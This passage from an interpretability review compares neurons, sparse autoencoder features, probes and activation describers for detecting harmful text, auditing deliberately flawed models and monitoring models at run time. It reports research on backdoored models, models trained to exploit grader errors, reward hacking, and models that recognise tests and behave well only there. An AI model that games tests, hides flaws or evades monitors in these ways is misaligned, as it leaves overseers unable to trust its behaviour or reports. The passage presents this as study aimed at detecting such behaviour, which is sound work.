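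At spotting harmful text, these neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. That is a good result for a method that uses no labels, and the two kinds of search are the right baselines for someone without labels. The result doesn't show that neurons are better than SAE features, because the poor detection score for SAE features in AxBench came from different models and texts. A trained classifier is still the better choice for someone who has labels or can get a language model to write some.

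For steering, Shone and Dunlap added the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons have a structural advantage over SAE features in the residual stream because each neuron has separate vectors for what it detects and what it writes. A researcher can therefore choose neurons by the first vector for detection and by the second for steering, whereas Arad and colleagues had to recover this distinction by experiment. But matching a trained vector may be a modest achievement, because prompting did much better than the trained vector in AxBench.

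Detectors made of neurons also work outside text. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns from Frozen MLLM Neurons* (2026) looks for events such as violence in videos, using three models that process both images and language. Neuron activations scored 1.44 to 2.29 points higher in AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) than the residual stream after the same layer. On one collection of violent videos, they scored 4.45 to 6.71 points higher in average precision, a measure more sensitive to false alarms. The comparison may favour neurons because the method selects from a set of candidate units, and the residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. A probe that combined all the coordinates might close the gap.

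Detection can require knowing how neurons activate as well as which ones matter. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used "safety neurons" to detect unsafe outputs before the model wrote them. The neurons most important for safety largely overlapped with those most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns in the shared neurons. The neurons' activation values might therefore distinguish a safe answer from a helpful one, though a list of the neurons would not.

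### Looking for a hidden flaw

Auditing is harder than detection because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers practise on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of the systems that grade AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. SAEs helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much they could have found using features alone.

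Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to AI agents. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data. Although the test covered only one model with one planted flaw, it is better evidence for descriptions than a few readable examples, because the agents' conclusions could be checked.

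Descriptions also helped with a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The researchers then found faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They could check the data directly, so the finding doesn't depend on the description being accurate. A tool that invents details can still be useful to an auditor if its leads are easy to check.

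For auditing, Shone and Dunlap tried their comparison of finetuned neurons with the originals on three kinds of model organism:

- models with backdoors
- models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely
- models that had undergone subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's apparently unrelated outputs

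The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions from the original model remain useful. With some of their methods, an auditor can find the behaviour from the weights without first guessing the trigger.

The main requirement for comparing neurons is a clean original model. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the website Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. The originals are often public, so an auditor could compare neurons, but would have to separate the changes that removed refusals from those that added a backdoor. If a flaw arose during the original training, no clean version exists.

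### Watching a model while it runs

A monitor has to make judgements while the model is working, often without time to investigate each one. The need for monitoring is growing. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the steps into words, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

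Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet trust them as the main defence. Errors in the text are a bigger problem in monitoring than in an audit, because an invented detail can raise a false alarm and a missing one can cause the monitor to overlook behaviour it should flag.

Some of what these tools look for also can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody has a record of a model's unspoken suspicions, so the team relied on indirect checks. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. We would expect both results if the descriptions were right, but they can't show that any particular description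 is.

A probe takes much less compute than a describer. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe on the residual stream takes about 4,096 multiplications per token. A describer that is a full copy of the model takes roughly 8 billion for every token it writes, so a 200-token description takes about 400 million times as many multiplications as running the probe on one token. A company could run the probe on everything and use the describer only for cases that look suspicious.

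Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company reports that its probes, which take little compute, can detect this signal in real time. Kowal, who co-wrote the case for neurons as an interpretable basis, also co-wrote this paper. Even researchers who think neurons are the best units for understanding a model may use a direction across a whole layer to detect a behaviour.

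### Judging methods by tasks

Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should generally judge interpretability this way. They want researchers to give each project a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and to try the simplest methods first.

Their argument draws on their experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. They could improve this accuracy, but couldn't say what an improvement let anyone do. They think they learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier made of interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

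Their favourite example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that its rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, without needing to know how the model recognised a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features didn't beat it.

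The example shows that partial understanding can be valuable. But the intervention might have side effects, a weakness that Nanda and colleagues point out for this kind of work in general. A vector could raise the rate of misbehaviour just by damaging the model.

A method can also score well on a proxy task and fail at the real one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception. Which level works best also depends partly on the task chosen. Probes suit named concepts with plenty of labels, comparing neurons suits finetuned models whose original is public, and tools that can suggest unexpected explanations suit odd behaviour that nobody has explained.

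More controversially, they would also judge attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by practical usefulness instead of approximation error. They call such work one bet among several and don't say it should stop. But they prefer work that becomes useful within about ten years, and Lindsey's team now aims for 6 to 18 months. A correct theory of how networks compute could take longer than that to become useful, and by this standard it would look like a failure until then.

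### Useful, true, or both

A method can succeed at these tasks without finding the model's real units. The word counts in AxBench detected concepts with an AUC of 0.91 without using the model's activations, so they can't have revealed anything about those activations. A probe on activations can succeed for equally superficial reasons, by finding information that the model carries but never uses, or a cue that happens to occur with the concept in the training texts.

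Steering is somewhat better evidence, because it tests whether the model's behaviour changes. But steering can put a model into states it never reaches by itself, as Hewitt's vector with four meanings may do. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but the behaviour may normally depend on a different direction.

An explanation can be true even if it is no use. A company that wanted to block requests for weapons would be better off with a probe than with a perfect account of the 286,000 or so neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on a typical token. Similarly, switching off one of Llama's six "an" neurons changes almost nothing, however accurately someone has described it.

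An explanation's usefulness for a task is good evidence that it is correct when the task would be hard to do with a wrong explanation. Detecting a concept in familiar text is rarely such a task. Nanda and colleagues suggest tasks that come closer: designing an input that should fool the model if the explanation is right, or finding a minimal change to a prompt that should stop the model from deceiving. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a test of this kind when they used it to predict correctly that the full model would fail on long lists. A probe might have detected nested lists just as well, but it would not have given researchers a reason to test longer ones.
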